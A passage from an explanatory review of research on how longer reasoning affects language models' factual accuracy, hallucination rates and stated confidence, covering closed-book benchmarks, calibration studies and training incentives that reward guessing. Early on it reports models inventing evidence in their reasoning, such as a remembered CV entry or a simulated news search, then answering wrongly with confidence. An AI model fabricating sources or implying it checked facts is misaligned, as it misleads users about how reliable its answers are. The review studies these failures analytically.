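At high effort, the model's chain of thought was many times longer. It began with 2008 and 2004, then suggested that the AAAI had recognized him "maybe in 2005". The model then claimed to remember reading a sentence that gave 2005 as the year. It wrote that his CV "maybe lists" the fellowship under 2005, and later that the AAAI's website lists him among the 2005 Fellows. It returned several times to the instruction to answer only if sure, each time producing another supposed memory of the same date. Eventually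 it wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that as its answer.

The model had no access to a CV or a website, so it had made up all of this evidence. It also wrote that the AAAI began naming Fellows in 2001, which ruled out the right answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked about the bond set for a defendant in Florida in 2006. With 256 thinking tokens, it declined to answer. With 512, the summary of its thinking described a "mental simulation" of a search in which CNN and The New York Times both reported a $2 million bond. The model answered $2,000,000, but the bond was $3,000. A reader of that summary could easily have thought the model had checked the figure against two news outlets.

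Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which seems a fair description of these two cases. Their evidence that it is a general cause of errors is weaker. They measured where gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answer first appeared in its thinking on SimpleQA. It appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, and they conclude that the wrong answer appears earlier with longer thinking. However, the high-effort chains were on average more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens in them than in the low-effort chains. Most of a long chain does come after the wrong answer first appears, and that answer tends to recur. But the study doesn't give the same measurements for right answers, which may recur just as often.

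### Why thinking cannot add the missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They define an arbitrary fact as one whose answer, $A$, is equally likely to be any of $m$ candidates and can't be predicted from other facts. A person's birthday nearly fits this definition.

Training may leave some information about $A$ in the model $M$, if the fact appeared in the training data. After training, the model is fixed. The chain of thought $T$ then depends only on the question, the model and the random choices involved in picking each word. Neither the question nor the random choices contain any information about $A$, so any information about it in the chain of thought must come from the model. The final response $R$ depends on the question and the chain of thought, which gives a sequence in which each stage can learn about $A$ only from the stage before:

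$$A \rightarrow M \rightarrow T \rightarrow R$$

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, states that information about the starting point cannot increase along such a sequence. For a given question,

$$I(A;R) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Measured in bits, it also limits how often the response can be right:

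$$P(R = A) \le \frac{I(A;M) + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

Suppose there are 32 possible years and the model has no information about which is right. The formula limits its accuracy to 1/5, or 20%, however long it thinks. This limit is generous, since a blind guess would be right only about 3% of the time.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for wrong answers. If a model can get at most 20% of such questions right and it answers half of them, it must get at least 30% of the questions wrong. If longer thinking leads it to answer 70%, it must get at least 50% wrong. The evidence that longer thinking makes a model answer more often comes from the experiments, not the mathematics.

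The argument is sound, but it only partly explains the flat accuracy. It shows that accuracy has a ceiling, but not how much thinking a model needs to reach it. A model might contain a fact but fail to produce it straight away, and thinking could then help without adding information. The flat results suggest that most of the models had already retrieved nearly everything they could at the lowest setting.

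### Facts a model can retrieve, derive or look up

Comparing a little thinking with none supports that reading. The table shows what happened on SimpleQA when the researchers switched thinking on at its lowest setting, or at its normal length for Qwen3-8B. The models averaged about 190 to 620 thinking tokens per question.

| SimpleQA, thinking off → on | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
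| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |

GPT-5 mini gives the clearest evidence that thinking can retrieve a stored fact. With thinking, it got more questions right while declining to answer far more, so extra guessing can't explain the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got more right, but it attempted many more questions and its wrong answers rose even faster. Qwen3-8B apparently had few of the facts stored, but thinking still helped it a good deal by raising the share of questions it declined from a fifth to two thirds.

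Longer thinking can also help when a model has to derive the answer from facts it knows. One FRAMES question asks who would have been the British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped thinking just after working out that she would have been born in 1958, and it wrongly answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it went through the prime ministers of the 1960s and correctly answered Harold Wilson. On FRAMES, 71.5% of the errors this model avoided with the larger budget became right answers, whereas the errors Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA mostly became "I don't know".

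Many professional questions require both recall and reasoning. To work out a child's dose, a model must recall the dose per kilogram and multiply it by the child's weight. Thinking can help with the multiplication, but it can't supply a dose per kilogram that the model never learned.

Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theory assumes. If patients take nine in ten drugs of a certain class once a day, a model can guess "once a day" for an unfamiliar drug in that class and usually be right. Zhao and colleagues extend the formula to cases like this, where some answers are much more likely than others. The extended formula allows higher accuracy, but the information in the model still limits the model's accuracy.

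A search tool removes that limit, because the documents it finds can contain information that the model lacks. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on the same 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, each of which describes an obscure item through several indirect clues. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the wrong-answer share from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens did not improve accuracy, and the wrong-answer share rose by more than 10 percentage points.

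### Closed-book answers in late 2026

AA-Omniscience v1.1 is a current test of the same ability. Each model answers its 3,000 questions once, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places, at its three highest effort levels. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the net score.

| Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong-answer share |
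|---|---|---|---|
| High effort | 77% | 64 | about 13% |
| Xhigh effort | 78% | 65 | about 13% |
| Max effort | 79% | 67 | about 12% |

In these figures from Artificial Analysis, extra thinking adds a little accuracy without adding wrong answers, unlike with GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b. But the table leaves out the model's two lowest levels, and differences of a point could be rounding. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the original version of the test were just as flat, at 44 with high effort and 43 with xhigh, according to Jackson and colleagues. But these two levels are not very far apart, with 25.6 million tokens at high effort and 32.3 million at xhigh across the company's whole test suite, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page.

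Models have improved much more between generations than between effort levels. Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% in the original test in November 2025. It therefore answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Fable 5.2's 12% comes from a version of the test without the easiest questions, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference between 49% and 12%.

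Some of that progress comes from models that store more facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy on this test was strongly related to size among models with downloadable weights. That fits the information argument, since a larger model can hold more facts.

The rest comes from models that decline to answer more readily when they don't know. Gemini 3 Pro led the test in November 2025 with a net score of 13 despite an 88% hallucination rate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The rate is down to 4% for both Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate on v1.1, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions.

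New versions of a model aren't always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Longer thinking had a similar effect on GPT-5, but here the change came from a new version of the model. GPT-6 Astra avoided this trade-off. At max effort, its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

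Astra's 51% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong, since the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model with 61.6% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 49.8% answers about 19% of all questions wrongly:

$$(1 - 0.616) \times 0.498 \approx 0.19$$

With an accuracy of only 20%, the same hallucination rate would mean wrong answers to about 40% of the questions.

### OpenAI's changing figures for Astra

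The same two models get much lower rates on OpenAI's own hallucination test. When the company announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within about three hours, the page showed 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening the original figures were back. Forlini (2026) found these changes by comparing archived copies of the page and reported them in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

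OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate. A variation of a few points matters little for an accuracy of 80%, but it is about as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on Astra gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't tell whether chance could explain the change. If the test had 500 questions, 4.2% and 2% would be 21 errors and 10, a difference that chance could just about produce between two runs. With 5,000 questions, they would be 210 and 100, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The two models' rates also fell together,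 by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and later returned exactly to their earlier levels, which looks more like a change in how OpenAI measured them than random variation.

The gap between 4.2% and Artificial Analysis' 51% is easier to explain. AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen to be hard for leading models, allows no tools and leaves right answers out of the denominator. OpenAI also states in its announcement that the scores it reports are the best at any effort level, so a user who keeps the default setting may see a different rate. Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all the published figures, but the size of its lead varies. Sol's rate is 1.8 times Astra's on Artificial Analysis' test, 2.9 times in OpenAI's original figures and 4.7 times in those it withdrew.

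## Does longer thinking make stated confidence more accurate?

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether longer thinking makes stated confidence more accurate. Yoon and colleagues concluded that reasoning models express their confidence more accurately than ordinary models, while Mei and colleagues concluded that they "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". In one case, when gpt-oss-20b thought for longer about an AAAI fellowship, its wording went from "maybe" to "fairly sure" without any new evidence. If that were typical, longer thinking would make stated confidence less accurate.

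Both findings can be right because the comparisons were different. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that think at length with models that don't. Mei and colleagues gave models that already think at length a larger reasoning budget. Some thinking can make stated confidence more accurate even if additional thinking does not.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Yoon and colleagues tested six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters, each against an ordinary model from the same family. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of trivia and four of harder multiple-choice questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's confidence was better on every measure. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

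The two models were almost equally accurate on TriviaQA (71.8% and 72.7%), so accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference in their calibration. It could have mattered because a model that always states 95% looks better calibrated the more questions it gets right. On the other trivia set, NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right seven percentage points less often than its ordinary counterpart and still had the lower ECE and the higher AUROC. The two models tested on TriviaQA did differ in how much of the confidence scale they used. The ordinary Qwen model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two of the ten confidence bands, while R1-Distill spread its answers more widely, though it rarely went below 55%.

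The count of 33 is slightly too high. The paper acknowledges three exceptions, in which the ordinary model had the higher AUROC, but its full results contain a fourth. On one set of mathematics questions, R1-Distill's ECE was 0.105, against 0.094 for the ordinary model. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking switched on, also have identical figures to three decimal places on all six question sets. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. This matters because Qwen3 offers the cleanest comparison, between the same model with thinking on and off. However, Qwen3 also did better with thinking on in a further test that left out QwQ. When the models chose only a verbal label, such as "highly likely", switching thinking on cut Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079.

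*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that stated confidence correlates more strongly with being right in reasoning models than in ordinary models. Reasoning models also gave finer-grained figures, stating a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of cases, compared with 91.4% for ordinary models.

### What the doubts in the chain contribute

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues stopped chains of thought at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On trivia questions, the reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the chain progressed, although their answers improved little. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend.

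The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill's finished chains, mostly with the help of GPT-4.1, and had the model state its answer and confidence again.

| R1-Distill on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without the passage on its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
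| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| No chain of thought | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Without the alternatives and backtracking, calibration was slightly worse than with no chain at all. The chain then contained only the case for the final answer, so it isn't surprising that the model became more confident. This shows that the model's stated confidence depends on what its chain contains. Removing the doubts also made the model worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, so the doubts carried some information about which answers were wrong.

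Removing the hedging phrases made R1-Distill's calibration worse, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Without the phrases, the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 65% were mostly wrong. This version would be more useful to a developer who can correct the confidence figures afterwards.

Ordinary models also benefited from writing out their doubts. When Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of R1-Distill's thinking, expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4 and from 0.135 to 0.091 for the ordinary Qwen model. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from the text a model writes rather than from special training.

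Reasoning text can also distort other measures of confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that read images, found that reasoning raised the probability of the answer's tokens whether or not the answer was right. Once a chain of reasoning has converged on an answer, that answer is the most likely text to come next. The study found no such systematic inflation in stated confidence, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence also follows a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

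### Ten bands or a bare number

The calibration gain in Yoon and colleagues' study depends heavily on how they asked the models to state confidence. In one variant, the models wrote a probability directly instead of choosing one of the ten bands.

| ECE, ordinary model → reasoning model | Ten bands | Bare number |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.195 → 0.184 |
| TriviaQA, GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.103 → 0.080 |
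| TriviaQA, EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.163 → 0.133 |
| NonambigQA, Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.374 → 0.380 |
| NonambigQA, GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.217 → 0.306 |
| NonambigQA, EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.357 → 0.330 |

When the models stated their confidence as a bare number, R1-Distill lost most of its calibration advantage on TriviaQA, and two of the three reasoning models were worse calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts on the harder questions in NonambigQA. But in every pair, the reasoning model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a higher AUROC on both sets. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model identify which of its answers are doubtful, but it doesn't ensure that the stated confidence is accurate.

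This helps explain why *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) got the opposite result when it tested the same two Qwen-based models on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.623 for the ordinary model and 0.702 for R1-Distill. It asked for confidence as a percentage rather than a band. SimpleQA is also much harder than TriviaQA. Both models answered wrongly or declined more than 90% of its questions, so they could have achieved a low ECE only by stating very low confidence on nearly all of them.

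Declined questions also distort the comparison. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, the ordinary model declined 2,492 questions and R1-Distill declined 76. The ECE leaves out declined questions, so the ordinary model's score excluded many of the questions on which it was least sure. On the questions both models answered, the gap was smaller, with an ECE of 0.591 for the ordinary model and 0.640 for R1-Distill. Skywork-OR1, which its developers built by training R1-Distill further with reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.600 on the shared questions.

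At a larger scale, reasoning also improved calibration on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.324 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.515 for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. On graduate-level science questions, every reasoning model that Zeng and colleagues tested was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart. R1's ECE was 0.082, compared with 0.354 for V3.

### When the answer is a list

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models to list every valid course timetable under a set of constraints, or every group of numbers in a set that adds up to a target. They compared each model's confidence with its recall, the share of valid solutions it found.

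The ordinary models stopped early and stated high confidence, with an ECE above 0.78 in every family. Reasoning models did better, with OpenAI's o4-mini below 0.10, but the open ones stayed above 0.56. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning models after different numbers of reflection steps. After more steps, the models had found more solutions and stated lower confidence, which is the desired change in a model that starts out overconfident.

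Recall is an odd measure to compare with confidence, though. On the number problems, Qwen3-8B with thinking found 21% of the solutions, and its ECE of 0.68 implies an average confidence of about 90%. But 86% of the solutions it listed were correct. The model was nearly calibrated if its confidence referred to whether the listed solutions were correct, but far too confident if it referred to whether the list was complete. A user who sees "90% confident" beneath a list can't tell which one the figure describes.

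### A larger budget for the same model

Yoon and colleagues also tried to make their reasoning models think for longer by adding "Wait" to the chain, but this didn't reliably improve the Brier score any further. So although the models' stated confidence became more accurate over the course of a normal chain, the study doesn't support the idea that more thinking keeps improving it.

Mei and colleagues ran the more detailed test, using five question sets and four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025. The models' stated confidence was typically above 85%, even on wrong answers. Two of the models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also tested at low, medium and high reasoning settings. On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although the paper's abstract gives a different impression.

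The result varied with the type of question. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, raising the thinking level from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about five points, half as much as their accuracy. Little changed on questions the models already found easy. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer thinking on closed-book questions adds many wrong answers and few right ones.

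Deeper reasoning tends to raise confidence whether or not it improves accuracy, which explains all these results. Calibration improves where accuracy rises faster than confidence and worsens where accuracy stays flat. Consistent with this, across all the question sets, the models gave more answers at 90–95% confidence when they reasoned more deeply, and a smaller share of those answers was right.

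ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, ran a similar comparison on a newer model, GPT-5. Their 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions include sums, spatial puzzles, requests for a particular word in a well-known book, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Always guessing at 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

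The improvement came entirely from the first increase in effort. It may not reflect better calibration, because a Brier score also falls when a model gets more questions right. OpenAI's models refused some of the word questions, mostly on copyright grounds, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Any change in the number of refusals between effort levels would have affected the score.

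Zeng and colleagues, Guan and colleagues and *The Cost of Reasoning* all report that longer chains of thought go with lower confidence. But they compare chains for different questions, and hard questions produce both long chains and low confidence. The correlation would therefore appear even if extra thinking on any one question always raised confidence.

### Looking only at the wrong answers

The most quoted evidence that deeper reasoning makes stated confidence less accurate comes from the questions in Mei and colleagues' study that a model answered wrongly at all three reasoning depths. On these questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high depth.

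No answer in this subset is right, so accuracy is zero in every bin and the formula for ECE reduces to the model's average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|0 - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| = \text{average confidence}$$

o3-mini's average confidence on its persistent errors therefore rose by 7 points. That would worry anyone who relies on the model for such questions, but it doesn't show that calibration got worse. A perfectly calibrated model would also become more confident on its persistent errors if thinking made it more accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. With longer thinking, it keeps those 60 right answers, adds 20 more, and states 80% on every question. It is calibrated both times, but its confidence on the 20 remaining errors has risen from 60% to 80%.

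| | Shorter thinking | Longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on every answer | 60% | 80% |
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| ECE on all 100 questions | 0 | 0 |
| ECE on the 20 questions missed both times | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| ECE on the 60 questions right both times | 0.40 | 0.20 |

This model seems to have become much more overconfident on the persistent errors and better calibrated, by the same amount, on the persistent successes. Both impressions come from sorting the questions by outcome, which was unavailable to the model when it stated its confidence. Users would be better off with the longer thinking. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 75%. It would then decline every question after shorter thinking and score 0, but answer every question after longer thinking and score 20.

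A fair test groups answers by stated confidence and checks how many are right in each group. By that test, Mei and colleagues' evidence against deeper reasoning consists of the SimpleQA result and the falling accuracy of answers given with 90–95% confidence. Both findings are real, but they support a narrower conclusion than the rise in confidence on wrong answers seems to support.

### Asking a second time

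Mei and colleagues also tested whether reviewing the reasoning could correct overconfidence. They gave the first chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. The copy could change the confidence but not the answer. In the first of three versions, they neutrally asked the copy to reason about its uncertainty. In the second, they asked it to find flaws in the reasoning. The third was the same as the second but withheld the original confidence figure.

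The neutral request made calibration slightly worse on average. Asking for flaws generally improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers at 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. Claude had started out the best calibrated, which left it less room to improve but doesn't explain why it got worse.

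One possible reason is that a chain of thought can persuade whoever reads it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak models judging answers accepted more of them when the reasoning was included. A chain can stay coherent after an early mistake. In one example, a model attributed a Green Day song to the wrong album and then reasoned consistently from that error.

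For the two models that the second pass helped, the request to find flaws may simply have lowered confidence on all answers, right or wrong. That would improve ECE on SimpleQA, where the models were far too confident, and slightly worsen it on easier questions. Average calibration on StrategyQA, an easier set, did get slightly worse when the request withheld the original figure. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the second pass lowered confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

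Zeng and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which the same model answered and then assessed its confidence in a second turn. This mostly worsened calibration in the large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, whose ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551 on SimpleQA and from 0.082 to 0.119 on the graduate-level science questions. Some smaller models improved, particularly on mathematics. Developers therefore have to test a second pass on their own model and questions.

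### Predicting how confident experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) makes the broadest claim against longer thinking. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) marks many findings in its reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed these labels from 300 sentences and asked models to predict them. They also asked models to predict how the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had classified 1,053 substances and exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

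Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted 41.7% of the climate labels correctly without thinking. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On the cancer labels, its accuracy fell from 66.9% without thinking to 62.2% at the maximum. The confidence levels it predicted for the climate statements were also too high, by an average of 6% without thinking and 21.3% with 384 tokens.

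The accuracy figures don't support the paper's statement that larger budgets "consistently" do harm, since the climate score was the same at the largest budget as at the smallest. Most of the reported growth in overconfidence also occurred below 400 tokens, which is too few to count as long thinking. Zhao and colleagues found that a budget of 256 tokens often cut off the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 models, so some of these predictions may have come from unfinished reasoning.

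A more basic problem is that the task doesn't measure a model's confidence in its own answers. If a model predicts "high" for a sentence that the IPCC labelled "low", it has overestimated the experts' confidence in a claim about the climate. The researchers didn't ask how sure the model was of its prediction. A model could predict many labels wrongly and still be perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence matched its low accuracy. Misjudging the strength of scientific evidence is a serious fault in a system that people consult about health or climate, but Yoon and Mei and their colleagues measured a different fault.

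Lacombe and colleagues report a much larger effect from search. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 48.7% of the climate labels correctly by reasoning alone and 89.3% with web search. They take this as a sign that access to evidence helps models more than longer reasoning does. However, the test sentences come from public IPCC reports, where each one ended with its label in brackets, so a search for the sentence could find the label too. The paper describes no step to block the IPCC's own pages or to check whether the model had copied labels from them.

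Copying would explain why the score jumped so much. A small model trained on thousands of labelled IPCC sentences scored only 53.7%, and three educated people without expertise in the field scored 36.2%. The 89.3% is good evidence that search helps when the answer is already online. The researchers would need statements whose labels were not yet online to show that a model can use evidence to judge how certain a claim is.

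### A small study with impossible figures

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that a model commits to an early guess and then gains confidence by elaborating on it. Their theory assumes that the model never abandons its first guess, so it follows almost by definition that confidence rises and accuracy doesn't. They tested this on 47 trick questions by telling Llama-3.1-8B, a small non-reasoning model, to think briefly, step by step or exhaustively.

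The evidence is weak, and it doesn't support the title. Calibration was best with the largest reasoning budget. Expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with a little, 0.050 with more and 0.015 with the most. Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence figure, which could skew these results because a model may be less likely to give a clear number when it is unsure.

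The ECE figures also can't be right. Positive and negative gaps in different bins can cancel out in an overall average but not in ECE, so ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} \ge \bigl|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr|$$

At the largest reasoning budget, the study reports an overall gap of 0.245 between stated confidence and accuracy, which makes an ECE of 0.015 impossible. The reported gaps may be correct, and they fell from 0.493 without reasoning to 0.245 at the largest budget. If they are correct, this small model became less overconfident when it reasoned, but it still stated about 98% confidence while getting only 74% of the questions right.

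### Newer models

None of these studies varied the reasoning budget of a model released in the second half of 2026, so it is still unknown whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra becomes more overconfident at higher effort. The closest recent experiment is *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each problem. Their confidence was often more accurate afterwards, and the changes were smaller on trivia than on problems that take several steps.

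Logic problems were the main exception. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE on them rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The drop in AUROC matters more, because relabelling the confidence figures could not fix it. The result also limits what we can conclude from the earlier comparisons of thinking with not thinking, since a fairly recent model's confidence became less accurate after it reasoned through the kind of problem that reasoning is supposed to help with.

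Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from around mid-2026 but did not vary how long they thought. On a chart-reading quiz, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both got 97.1% right. Sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, close to its accuracy, while Fable 5's was too low at 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average stated confidence was 97.8%, but it got 84.3% right.

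That quiz was easy for most of the models. In a harder test of 41 questions about financial documents, Sol was right 82.9% of the time when given only the relevant files and 78.9% when it had to find them among many others. Sánchez writes that a model there "states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong". The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few questions and an audit found that the grading method affected several of the conclusions. But the close match between Sol's confidence and accuracy on the charts came from a task it almost always got right, and a model that stated 98% confidence in every answer would have matched just as well.

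## Why does training reward confident guessing?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a right final answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 on average and declining earns nothing. Guessing earns more on average than declining whenever the chance of being right is above zero. The reward also doesn't depend on how sure the answer sounds, so a lucky guess stated with certainty earns as much as a well-founded answer.

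A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), uses these rewards to change the model by comparing several attempts at the same question. Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose three of ten attempts are right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average is 0.3, so the right attempts are 0.7 above it and the other seven are 0.3 below. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as strongly as a wrong answer. If no attempt is right, all ten score 0 and the question has no effect on the model.

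Training therefore puts no direct pressure on a model to guess at questions it never gets right. But a habit of guessing learned on questions it sometimes gets right may carry over to those. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call tools they did not have, although the training involved no tools. The same increase appeared when a prompt merely switched reasoning on, so the reward can't be the only cause.

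### Guesses that start in pretraining

Models guess even before this stage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, the model would learn how statements about birthdays are written but find no pattern for working out a particular person's birthday.

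Nature published a later version of the paper in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its main theorem compares writing statements with judging them. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and let the model judge each one by whether it assigns the statement a high enough probability. Then

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misjudged share} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

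where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

For facts without a pattern, this gives a simple estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely misses a capital city because capitals come up again and again. (Invented references fit less well, since other texts usually mention a publication many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models store titles poorly.)

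The theorem describes a model that has just finished pretraining. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer, so the theorem alone does not explain why it still guesses so often.

### Benchmarks that give nothing for declining

Kalai and colleagues blame confident guessing on how developers measure progress. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a grader could well give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

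On a test where answers are marked only right or wrong, declining is never the best strategy, because some possible answer must have a chance above zero of being right and declining always scores zero. Developers choose data, methods and which models to release partly by such scores, so the incentive can shape a model even if the benchmark is never used as a training reward. This account of how companies work is plausible, but the proof about test scores doesn't establish it.

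Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with a note that only right answers count.

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
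| GPT-5 mini, told only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has the higher accuracy even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Once GPT-5 mini was given a reason to guess, it overtook o4-mini in accuracy, but it gained about 6 right answers per 100 questions and added 56 wrong ones. It had therefore been right to decline most of the questions it had declined.

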